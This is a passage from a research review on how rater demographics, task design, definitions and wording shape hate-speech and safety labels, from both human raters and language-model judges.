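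| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (n.s.) | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | 10.5% (n.s.) | 1.7% (n.s.) | 2.1% (n.s.) |
| D3CODE | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 0.4% (n.s.) | 1.1% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |

On average, demographics and culture each accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters. The average for culture falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged their own set of images. If the images about one culture were more stereotyped, its raters would look stricter. The DICES figure comes from just two countries, so it could reflect any difference between the Indian and American raters, including how Aroyo and colleagues recruited them.

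Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of the D3CODE ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They attributed 39.5% of the variance to individual differences, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions, though 25 of the 28 pairs of regions still differed significantly in their average ratings. The variance percentages are not directly comparable with those of Saakyan and colleagues, who divided the variance differently.

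### The ecological fallacy

A group difference can be real and still be a poor guide to any one member. In D3CODE, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher on average than raters in the English-speaking zone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.36). Individual strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.64 within a zone, so a randomly chosen rater from the African-Islamic zone will be stricter than one from the English-speaking zone only about 63% of the time. Even for the widest gap between zones, 0.49 points between the African-Islamic and Confucian zones, the figure is 71%.

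The averages are still reliable because individual differences largely cancel out in a large sample. The average strictness of 500 such people has a standard error of about 0.03 points, so a gap of 0.30 is easy to detect. A statistically significant gap can therefore be small compared with the differences between individuals.

The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's behavior from a group average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. White raters may on average be more likely to call African American English toxic, but this need not be true of any particular white rater. The researchers used about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans to test whether demographics help a model predict individual raters' labels.

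The baseline model had a shared component that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that rater's own labels. A second version added layers shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same layers but shuffled people among the groups, to check whether any gain came from the demographic information or just from a larger model. None of the differences were significant. For women's labels, the accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

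This seems to conflict with the finding that demographics predicted ratings in most of the eight datasets, but the models had different information to start with. Orlikowski and colleagues' baseline had already learned from about 17 labels per rater. The variances in D3CODE allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a model knows how offensive people generally find a comment and has seen n earlier ratings from a person, the remaining variance in its estimate of that person's strictness is

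1 / (1/0.43 + n/1.11).

With no earlier ratings, this is 0.43, and knowing the person's cultural zone lowers it by about 5%. A single earlier rating lowers it by 28%. After 17 ratings it is 0.06, and also knowing the zone lowers that by less than 1%. Group membership is therefore most useful for predicting the ratings of people with no earlier ratings, such as newly hired raters.

Orlikowski and colleagues mention other possible reasons for their result. They tested one trait at a time, although traits may matter in combination, and most of the comments did not concern the groups they modeled. Their raters all lived in one country, so the test can't show whether culture affects ratings.

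### Moral values and everyday advice

Raters' own values might explain more than their groups, which explain little. After rating the comments, the D3CODE raters answered 36 questions about six moral concerns, each scored on a five-point scale. The concerns included care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Davani and colleagues found that raters judged comments 0.14 points more offensive for each point they scored above their country's average on care, and 0.05 points more offensive for each point above it on purity.

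The country averages had no significant effect, and Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because the coefficient for a country's average care score (0.27) was larger than the individual one but imprecisely estimated, with only 21 countries (p = 0.087). The individual effect is also modest. Someone two points above the national average on care would rate comments 0.28 points higher, which is about the gap between the English-speaking and African-Islamic zones and less than half the standard deviation between individuals.

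Grouping people by their morals did not produce clearly more like-minded groups either. *D3CODE* sorted raters into six clusters with similar moral profiles and compared these with the eight regions. The most cohesive group was a moral cluster, but the regions were generally more distinct. Agreement was low within both kinds of group, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 for regions and from 0.07 to 0.18 for moral clusters, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

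These associations are much weaker than the one Sap and colleagues found between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts, partly because they averaged each rater's answers over five posts. They also measured an attitude directly related to those posts, whereas D3CODE measured raters' general principles and had them rate comments on many subjects. Someone who cares deeply about avoiding harm could still think that an insult to a church harms nobody.

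*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice, found hardly any differences between groups. In the study, 550 people judged 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a manager must decide whether to admit being as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team. Women and men differed by at most two percentage points in how often they favored the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41% of the time.

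Safety ratings could still differ between cultures despite this stability. English and American raters supplied about 93% of the judgments, so the study could hardly detect differences between distant cultures. The averages also combine hundreds of unrelated dilemmas, so opposite differences between groups could cancel out. Advice about layoffs is also less likely to divide demographic groups than a comment that insults one of them.

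The results suggest that knowing raters' groups should help most in predicting their labels when their earlier labels are unknown, when the pool spans distant cultures, and when the content concerns those groups. A fair test would need raters from many cultures, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each culture, who all rate many of the same items and answer questions about the subjects those items raise. Researchers could then compare predictions for new raters with predictions for raters whose earlier labels they have.

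Such a test would need far more raters per item than most datasets have. If three people from each of two zones rate a D3CODE comment, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 1 point, twice the widest gap between zones. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 49 raters from each zone on every comment, but D3CODE has about 30 ratings per comment from all zones combined. Hiring that many people is expensive, and Saakyan and colleagues found that language models could not reliably replace them.

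## How instructions and task layout change labels

The annotation instrument is everything about a labeling task except the item and the rater: the definitions, the questions and their order, the answer options and the screen layout. To measure how it affects labels, researchers randomly assign raters to different versions of the same task, so that the groups differ only by chance. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) did this with 917 American raters and 3,000 tweets. The raters all read the same definitions, but they applied the label "hate speech" between 26.8% and 33.5% of the time, depending on the version.

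### Five versions of one task

The researchers took the tweets from an existing collection and deliberately included many that had divided earlier raters. Each rater read a short tutorial with definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets in a single version of the task. Three raters labeled each tweet in each version. All raters judged whether a tweet contained hate speech, offensive language, both, or neither.

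| Version | What the rater did | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticked "hate speech", "offensive language", both or "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Judged hate speech on one screen and offensive language on the next | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Did the same as in B, but judged offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | Judged all 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same 50 for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
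| E | Did the same as in D, but judged offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The experiment varied layout and order, not wording, so it provides no evidence about what a different definition would have done.

Raters differ in strictness, so some of the gaps could reflect which raters were assigned to each version. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which differences between raters explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same holds here, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about one percentage point. The widest gaps, 6.7 points for hate speech and 7.4 for offensive language, would then be far too large to be due to chance. The 1.4-point gap between B and C on hate speech could easily be due to chance, although Kern and colleagues report it as highly significant.

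Raters using Version A said "yes" to one label or the other 78 times per 100 tweets, compared with 87 to 91 times in the other versions. Some may have ticked only one box when a tweet deserved two. Seeing the labels side by side may also have led raters to treat them as alternatives, and the tutorial encouraged this by defining offensive language as language that does not qualify as hate speech. Kern and colleagues cannot separate these explanations and concede that they should have added a sixth version with the answer options reversed. Version A also produced the fewest hate speech labels, and they suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

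None of the five layouts is obviously wrong. The variation that comes from choosing among defensible designs is called instrument uncertainty, and users of a dataset built with a single layout can't estimate it from the data. A developer who had used only version A would have reported 26.8% hate speech, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Of the other four versions, only C produced a result within that range.

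The layout also affects which tweets get a label. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each version and measured agreement between versions with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 (A and E) to 0.60 (A and B) for hate speech. If majorities call about 28% of tweets hateful, an alpha of 0.48 means that switching from A to E would change the label of roughly one tweet in five.

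Those changes cannot all be attributed to the layout, because each majority consisted of only two or three people. If half of all raters would call a tweet hateful, two groups of three have an even chance of reaching opposite majority labels even when they see the same layout. The experiment had no second set of raters using the same version, so it had no baseline for how often labels change by chance.

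### Models trained on each version

For each version, the researchers trained a copy of BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018, on that version's labels for 2,250 tweets. They tested each copy on the other 750 tweets, against the labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on "yes" labels and "no" labels. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.772 (trained on A) and 0.802 (trained on C) for offensive language, and between 0.681 (C) and 0.704 (B) for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others.

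These gaps are small, and training seems to have removed some of the accidental variation in the labels. Agreement between the models' hate speech predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, well above the agreement between majority labels.

For offensive language, however, version A still had an effect after training. The models trained on B, C, D and E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the model trained on A at only 0.68 to 0.75. This is the study's best evidence that screen layout can affect how a finished classifier behaves. But accuracy and agreement don't measure whether one model flags more tweets than another, which is what people would notice if it moderated their posts. Larger models may also respond differently to such labels. Kern and colleagues left open whether layout affects the labels when language models replace human raters.

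### Question order and the order of posts

In the earlier experiment by Eckman and colleagues, 1,007 raters labeled 20 tweets. Kern and colleagues report that raters labeled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first.

These versions also differed in which answer let raters skip the second question. When hate speech came first, they could skip it by answering "yes"; when offensive language came first, they could skip it by answering "no". Raters in a hurry therefore had a reason to say "yes" to hate speech in one version and "no" to offensive language in the other. The share of judgments that ended with neither label was 18% when hate speech came first and 27% when offensive language came first, as one would expect if some raters took the shorter route.

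The later experiment supports this explanation. Its raters answered both questions about every tweet, so they couldn't skip a question by choosing a particular answer. Reversing the order of the questions changed the hate speech share by only 1.4 points between B and C, and 1.7 points between D and E. Most of the original 7.3-point gap may therefore have come from the rule for skipping questions.

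The tweets a rater has just read also affect how they label the next ones. Eckman and colleagues found that raters called a middle group of tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The experiment used only 20 tweets, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other material. A rater quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) similarly described giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones.

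If contrast effects are common, a developer can change the labels by sorting the queue. Some developers do sort it, because they use a model to select the most informative items for raters to label.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) examined whether labels in the 3,000-tweet data drifted gradually as raters worked through a batch. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The researchers suggest that raters got tired or bored.

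The evidence for drift is weaker than the published significance levels imply. Each tweet appeared in the same position for all 15 of its raters, so the 44,550 labels reflect only 3,000 independent placements. If the tweets placed early in the batches happened to be slightly more hateful, the share of hateful labels would fall over the batch even if the raters never changed. Assuming the share of raters who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of 0.25 across tweets, chance would produce a trend at least this steep about one time in 14. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order limits their conclusions, and they recommend random ordering until someone identifies the cause.

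### What changes when the words change

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether giving raters a definition of hate speech changes their answers. They showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, while the other 31 relied on their own idea of hate speech. Everyone also said whether Twitter should ban each tweet.

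People who saw the rule called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech, compared with 40.3% in the other group, a difference that could be chance in so small a study (p = 0.26). The answers about banning differed more. People who hadn't seen the rule wanted to ban only 17.6% of the tweets, so they evidently thought Twitter should tolerate much of what they considered hateful. Those who had seen it wanted to ban 32.6%, and they gave different answers to the two questions only 3.6% of the time. Seeing the rule seems to have changed people's view of what Twitter should remove, or at least the answer they thought they should give.

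People who had seen the definition did not consistently agree with each other more than those who had not. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions.

A guideline can also tell raters about the author of a post. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed raters 1,351 tweets in three versions and collected five ratings per tweet for each version. The first version showed only the tweet. The second added the dialect that software had detected, and the third stated the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The results for tweets in African American English follow.

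| What raters saw | "Yes, offensive to me" | "Yes, could offend someone" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the information about race significantly reduced how offensive the raters themselves found the tweets.

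Besides giving information about the author, the instructions in both informed versions told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. The race version also gave worked examples in which tweets by Black authors containing such words were "not toxic". It warned raters that their future work might be limited if their answers were very different from what the researchers were looking for. Some raters may have understood the tweets better, and others may have given the answers the researchers seemed to want.

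Whether the new labels are better depends on the tweet. Knowing the author's dialect helps a rater recognize a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur. The same information might lead a rater to excuse a real insult, and the software sometimes gets the dialect wrong. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that priming raters in this way can reinforce their implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

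Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked raters to think about themselves instead of a post's author. Before labeling, 60 raters discussed a contested local event, such as a town hall meeting about housing for migrants, with a chatbot that asked about their own experience. The software then turned their answers into a short first-person story, which they could reread while they worked. Another 44 raters labeled without this preparation. Everyone judged ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender.

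The conversation raised the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3% and lowered the share of "not harmful" ratings from 23.2% to 17.3%. Agreement, already very low, fell from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07. Munir and colleagues take this drop as evidence that raters were drawing on their different experiences, not just guessing what the researchers wanted. But raters may guess differently or vary in how eager they are to please, so pressure to find harm could also have lowered agreement. The researchers wrote the posts so that a reader's background should matter, and they expect smaller effects on ordinary material.

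Examples in a guideline can influence raters too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 60% of the workers' questions. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", as did 59% of the workers' questions.

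A task may naturally call for certain questions, so raters' questions can resemble the examples in their instructions without being copied from them. To test for this, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. For a task about how long events last, 68% of the questions written with examples were "how long" questions, compared with 38% of those written without. For the other task, "What is the name" questions made up 32% with examples and 8% without.

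The study included few students. They were writing questions rather than judging harm, so the result applies most directly to the model answers that developers pay people to write for chatbots to imitate. It doesn't show whether raters copy examples in the same way when they label hate speech, which would matter in practice. In Kern and colleagues' experiment, every tweet that the tutorial presented as hate speech contained a slur. A rater who learned from the examples rather than the definition might look for slurs and miss contempt that is politely worded.

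### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Whether the effects of definitions and priming are a defect depends on what the developer wanted from the raters. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views as they would in an opinion survey, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's rule whether or not they agree with it.

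A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticize many datasets for providing neither. The dataset creators give raters a brief definition, leave the rest to their judgment and then treat the majority answer as correct, so the labels don't reflect a clear rule or a proper sample of opinion.

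To illustrate the contrast, the researchers had three groups of 20 British raters label the same 200 tweets, all of which had divided earlier raters. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used a detailed guideline to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but saw only a one-sentence definition.

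| Group | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa compares the agreement between raters, P, with the agreement P_e that they would reach by chance if they handed out the labels at random, using each one as often as they actually did:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

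Raters who gave their own opinion agreed 73.9% of the time. The published figures imply that they would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance (P_e), because one of the two labels was much more common than the other. Their agreement was only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with almost four fifths for the group with the detailed guideline.

The one-sentence definition had no measurable effect, which matches what Ross and colleagues found with Twitter's rule. Raters seem to fill the gaps in a short definition with their own opinions. Layout might also matter less when a guideline leaves fewer gaps, but Kern and colleagues used brief definitions throughout, so their experiment can't test this.

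In prescriptive annotation, high agreement mainly shows that raters understood the rule and followed it, though many developers treat it as a sign of good labels. The raters in the second group set aside their own views of hate speech, as the instructions asked, and applied the guideline author's view. A rule that counted every mention of immigration as hateful would also produce high agreement, as would a rule that counted none. Kappa therefore cannot show that a label is neutral, and the author's values can be harder to notice than the raters' because the labels don't record any disagreement with them.

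### One post under two definitions

Ross and colleagues give an example of a post that is hard to label, "the refugees will live off our money." Twitter's 2016 rule prohibited promoting violence against people, threatening them or directly attacking them because of a listed trait such as ethnicity, national origin or religion. The post makes an unfair prediction about refugees, but it doesn't promote violence or threaten anyone, a prediction about money is hardly a direct attack, and refugee status is not on the list. A rater who reads the rule narrowly will choose "not hate speech".

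The definition that Kern and colleagues used also covers language meant to degrade or insult members of a targeted group. It doesn't list the groups, so refugees qualify. The post portrays all of them as freeloaders, which is insulting, so a rater who applies this definition will choose "hate speech". Twenty careful raters could all give the post one label under the other definition and the opposite label under this one.

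Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, list five choices that make a definition broad or narrow:

- which groups it protects
- whether it protects socially dominant groups
- whether the speaker's identity matters
- what kind of negative reference counts
- what consequences the speech must risk

The two definitions give different labels here because they differ on which groups they cover and what kind of reference to a group counts. The broader one would also apply if the post said "bankers" instead of "refugees", because the post would still insult members of a group, but few people would call that hate speech.

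Raters could still disagree under either definition. One might count a sweeping generalization as a direct attack, and another might read the post as a sincere worry about public spending. The guideline's writer could settle both points by adding a sentence, but would have to decide how much the guideline should protect refugees from unfair claims.

### The case for a written rule

When a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, someone has to decide. If raters decide case by case, two people who write the same sentence may get different treatment because different raters saw their posts. A detailed rule makes the outcome more predictable. When raters disagree under such a rule, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and the developer can correct both. In descriptive annotation, where raters give their own opinions, an unusual label may be a minority opinion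 or a careless click. A good sample of opinion also needs dozens or hundreds of raters per post, according to Röttger and colleagues, whereas most datasets have three to five.

Critics can also dispute a written rule. Someone who thinks that refugees deserve protection can point to their absence from Twitter's list, but can't argue with the unstated reasons of three anonymous raters. Röttger and colleagues overstate the benefit when they say that this visibility creates accountability, because nobody has to answer a critic's objection and many companies don't publish their guidelines. Facebook's 300-page rules for its moderators, for example, became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

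Even when guidelines are published, readers cannot tell which rule led to a given label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters in ordinary prescriptive annotation record only their verdict, and proposes that they also record the rule behind it. A critic could then find every label that depended on the list of protected groups, and a developer who added refugees to the list would know which posts to send back to the raters.

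## Language models as raters, and the wording of their prompts

A developer who has written a rule for labeling or scoring text can give it to a language model instead of human raters. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge. Its main attraction is price. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. By 2026, according to Lambert, a human label cost a dollar or more and a model's label less than a cent. Models also make it easier to change the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that human raters have to learn a new policy and then label many outputs under it, whereas a model can apply a revised principle at once.

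### From a written principle to a reward

Anthropic's researchers introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They showed a model a user's prompt, two responses and a written principle, and had it pick the less harmful response. Its choices became preference labels for training a reward model, as in RLHF. People still compared responses, but only for helpfulness. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude. Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions of itself, including rankings of responses.

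A rubric splits the judgment into separate criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula for the reward that a response y to a prompt x earns:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y).

Here, s is the judge's score on criterion c, and w is that criterion's weight. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each score is 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail and all weights are equal. The reward is then the share of criteria the response meets.

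Suppose a rubric for a question about mixing two medicines has three criteria: the answer is correct, it warns of the danger, and it doesn't lecture the user. Of two correct responses, one leaves out the warning but doesn't lecture, and the other includes the warning but lectures. With equal weights, both score two thirds. If the warning counts double, they score 0.5 and 0.75, and training favors the response that lectures. Whoever sets the weights decides how much caution counts, which human raters would otherwise decide case by case.

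The rater can also be a language model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) split Claude's constitution into separately scored behaviors and used AI feedback to set the initial weights. Such training can be cheap. In one run in *Autorubric* (2026), with about seven criteria per prompt, the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

### Seven models, twelve task designs

Human labels depend partly on screen layout and question order, and models might have been immune to both. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had given to human raters. They kept the definitions and basic instructions fixed and varied three other things:

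- whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech in separate requests, together with offensive language first, or together with hate speech first
- whether it saw one tweet at a time or six
- whether it also had to state its confidence in each label

These choices make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 task designs. Seven models labeled every tweet three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each category.

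Median agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 between a model's runs of the same prompt design and 0.76 between its labels for different designs. The second figure uses each model's most common label from three runs, which removes some random variation, so the drop probably understates the effect of the design. A developer who checked the labels by running the same prompt again would have noticed little of this disagreement.

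The share of tweets labeled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from the choice of model. Averaged over the designs, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6% of tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8%, although OpenAI makes both. The table shows how three design choices changed each model's share, in percentage points, compared with a design that used separate requests, single tweets and no confidence scores.

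| Model | Hate speech at the starting point | Both labels together, offensive language first | Six tweets at a time | Asking for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +3.6 | −1.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +8.8 | +1.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | +11.0 | −12.3 |
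| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | −4.2 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | −0.8 | +2.7 |

Batching tweets, which cuts the cost by about three quarters, raised the share labeled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Because effects differ between models, averages are a poor guide. Asking for confidence lowered the share by 1 point on average, but raised it by about 0.9 points when Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that often failed to reproduce its own labels, is excluded.

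### What the design effects mean

Anyone who estimates a percentage from 3,000 tweets faces sampling error, because another 3,000 tweets would give a slightly different answer. For hate speech, this error has a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues added the variation that comes from repeated runs, task designs and models, which raised the standard deviation to 9.03 points. The design effect is the ratio of the two variances:

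(9.03 / 0.86)² ≈ 110.

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 110.6 for hate speech and 76.7 for offensive language. If the model and design are chosen arbitrarily from those tested, 3,000 tweets estimate the hate speech share about as precisely as 27 tweets would if sampling were the only source of error (3,000 / 110.6). For offensive language, they are equivalent to 39 tweets. The margin of error for hate speech grows from 1.7 points either way to 17.7. Labeling more tweets with the same setup would hardly reduce this margin, because the extra tweets pass through the same model and prompt.

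The design effect depends on the number of tweets as well as the models, because it compares instrument uncertainty with sampling error, which is larger in a smaller sample. With 300 tweets, the same instrument uncertainty would give a design effect of about 12. The
 calculation also treats all seven models as equally likely choices, though few developers would pick Llama 3.1 8B at random. With the model fixed and only the design uncertain, the design effect is 45.5 for hate speech and 57.7 for offensive language.

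Comparing percentage points avoids the problem of sample size. The models' shares had a standard deviation of 5.6 points for offensive language and 5.7 for hate speech across the twelve designs, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 points across the five layouts in the human experiment. No human rater had to state a confidence score, so a fairer comparison leaves out the designs that required one. The models' standard deviations then fall to 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones.

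Not every model appears to be more sensitive than people. Each model's spread across the twelve designs can be roughly estimated from its published coefficients. GPT-5.4's is about 1.5 points for offensive language and 2 for hate speech, below the human figures, while Llama 3.1 8B's is about 10 and 9. These estimates leave out any additional effect of combining design choices, so the true spreads are somewhat larger. The study included no models from Anthropic or Google.

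Pretesting the task on people would not have predicted how the models responded. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but it raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. The tasks differed slightly, though, because people could tick one box and move on, while the models had to judge each category.

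Reiter and colleagues also conclude that a model's stated confidence cannot replace a test of several designs, but their figures suggest that a developer could use it to find fragile labels. About 93% of the time, GPT-5.4 had lower average confidence in its labels for a tweet whose label changed between designs than for one whose label stayed the same. Confidence scores would not show how far the overall share might move, and they tracked agreement with human raters much less closely.

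The study did not train models on the labels. Training removed much of the variation between layouts in the human experiment, and it might do the same here. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It reports training the same small model with rubric rewards on medical and scientific questions, using five different judges. The trained models' scores varied substantially with the choice of judge alone.

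### Rewording a safety judge's prompt

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied the wording of prompts, which Reiter and colleagues had deliberately left unchanged. Zhang used HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful content, on which a model's score is the share of its responses that a judge considers harmful. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed responses from six models under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts asked for either a verdict on each claim in a response or one overall verdict, and they either assigned the judge an expert role or did not. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings meant to be equivalent.

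The share that DeepSeek V3 judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Rewording alone, with the structure and role unchanged, moved it by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points across all the prompts. One of the three wordings was usually the strictest. Its prompts with a role described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while another wording used "expert in AI safety assessment". The job title cannot be the full explanation, because the strictest wording's prompts without a role were also stricter.

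Copyright requests account for most of the variation. Across all six models, the harmful share of responses to these requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could contribute almost 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six-model average varied. The shared definition described harm as specific, actionable information that enables harmful behavior. Reproducing a song lyric doesn't obviously fit, so the judge had to decide cases the definition didn't settle, as human raters do when a definition is short. Better wording might settle such cases, but someone would first have to decide whether copying a lyric counts as harm.

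DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places. A company could therefore improve its position in a close ranking by choosing a favorable prompt. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate. Neither study varied wording, layout and judge model together in one experiment, so readers cannot simply add their effects together.

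### Whose ratings the models resemble

Replacing raters with a model removes their names and demographics from the record, but the model's labels can still resemble some people's judgments more than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compares the ratings of 23 models with those of 971 people who had rated texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on five-point scales. It compares whole distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average while one clusters in the middle and the other splits between the extremes.

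When the prompt included no demographic information, most models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closer to those of college graduates than to those of people with less schooling. They were about equally close to men's and women's ratings. Among models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black raters was 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which equals moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. Each group had only a few raters per text, so the distributions are rough, and the gaps shrank when the researchers matched the numbers of raters.

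*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that in most of its comparisons, language models' ratings were closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, though in one setup the closest groups varied by model. Using several models may not restore the range of opinion found among people. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models disagreed with one another less than people did about how harmful various stereotypes were. Nearly all the model families rated stereotypes about class and ideology as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as more harmful.

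### Personas as substitutes for raters

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a member of a group, such as Black women, made their ratings less like that group's in several cases. On offensiveness, a Black persona lowered the models' similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and a Black woman persona lowered it by 0.087. Black raters rated the texts 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offense easily. Personas generally moved base models, which have not had instruction training, closer to the groups.

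Giorgi and colleagues gave a model the recorded traits of the actual person behind each label in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The personas' ratings differed significantly in only 3.3% of the combinations of rater trait and target trait, compared with 46% for the human raters. Where both showed a difference, the strength and direction of the model's differences barely correlated with those of the humans (−0.105). These were small models, and a larger one might respond more to its persona. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that adding demographics to a small model's prompt raised its correlation with human ratings of the DIVE images from 0.024 to 0.23, but it calls the gain small and inconsistent.

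Saakyan and colleagues had models predict whether each of the four cultural quadrants would find an item unsafe, without asking them to adopt a full persona. On D3CODE, the models did not consistently do better than always answering "unsafe". A model trained to flag culturally sensitive items for human rating scored 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for flagging every item.

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for models as substitutes for human raters. They asked models what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, and checked the answers against at least 50 direct ratings per comment from members of that group. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. A model also did better than a single person asked to estimate the percentage.

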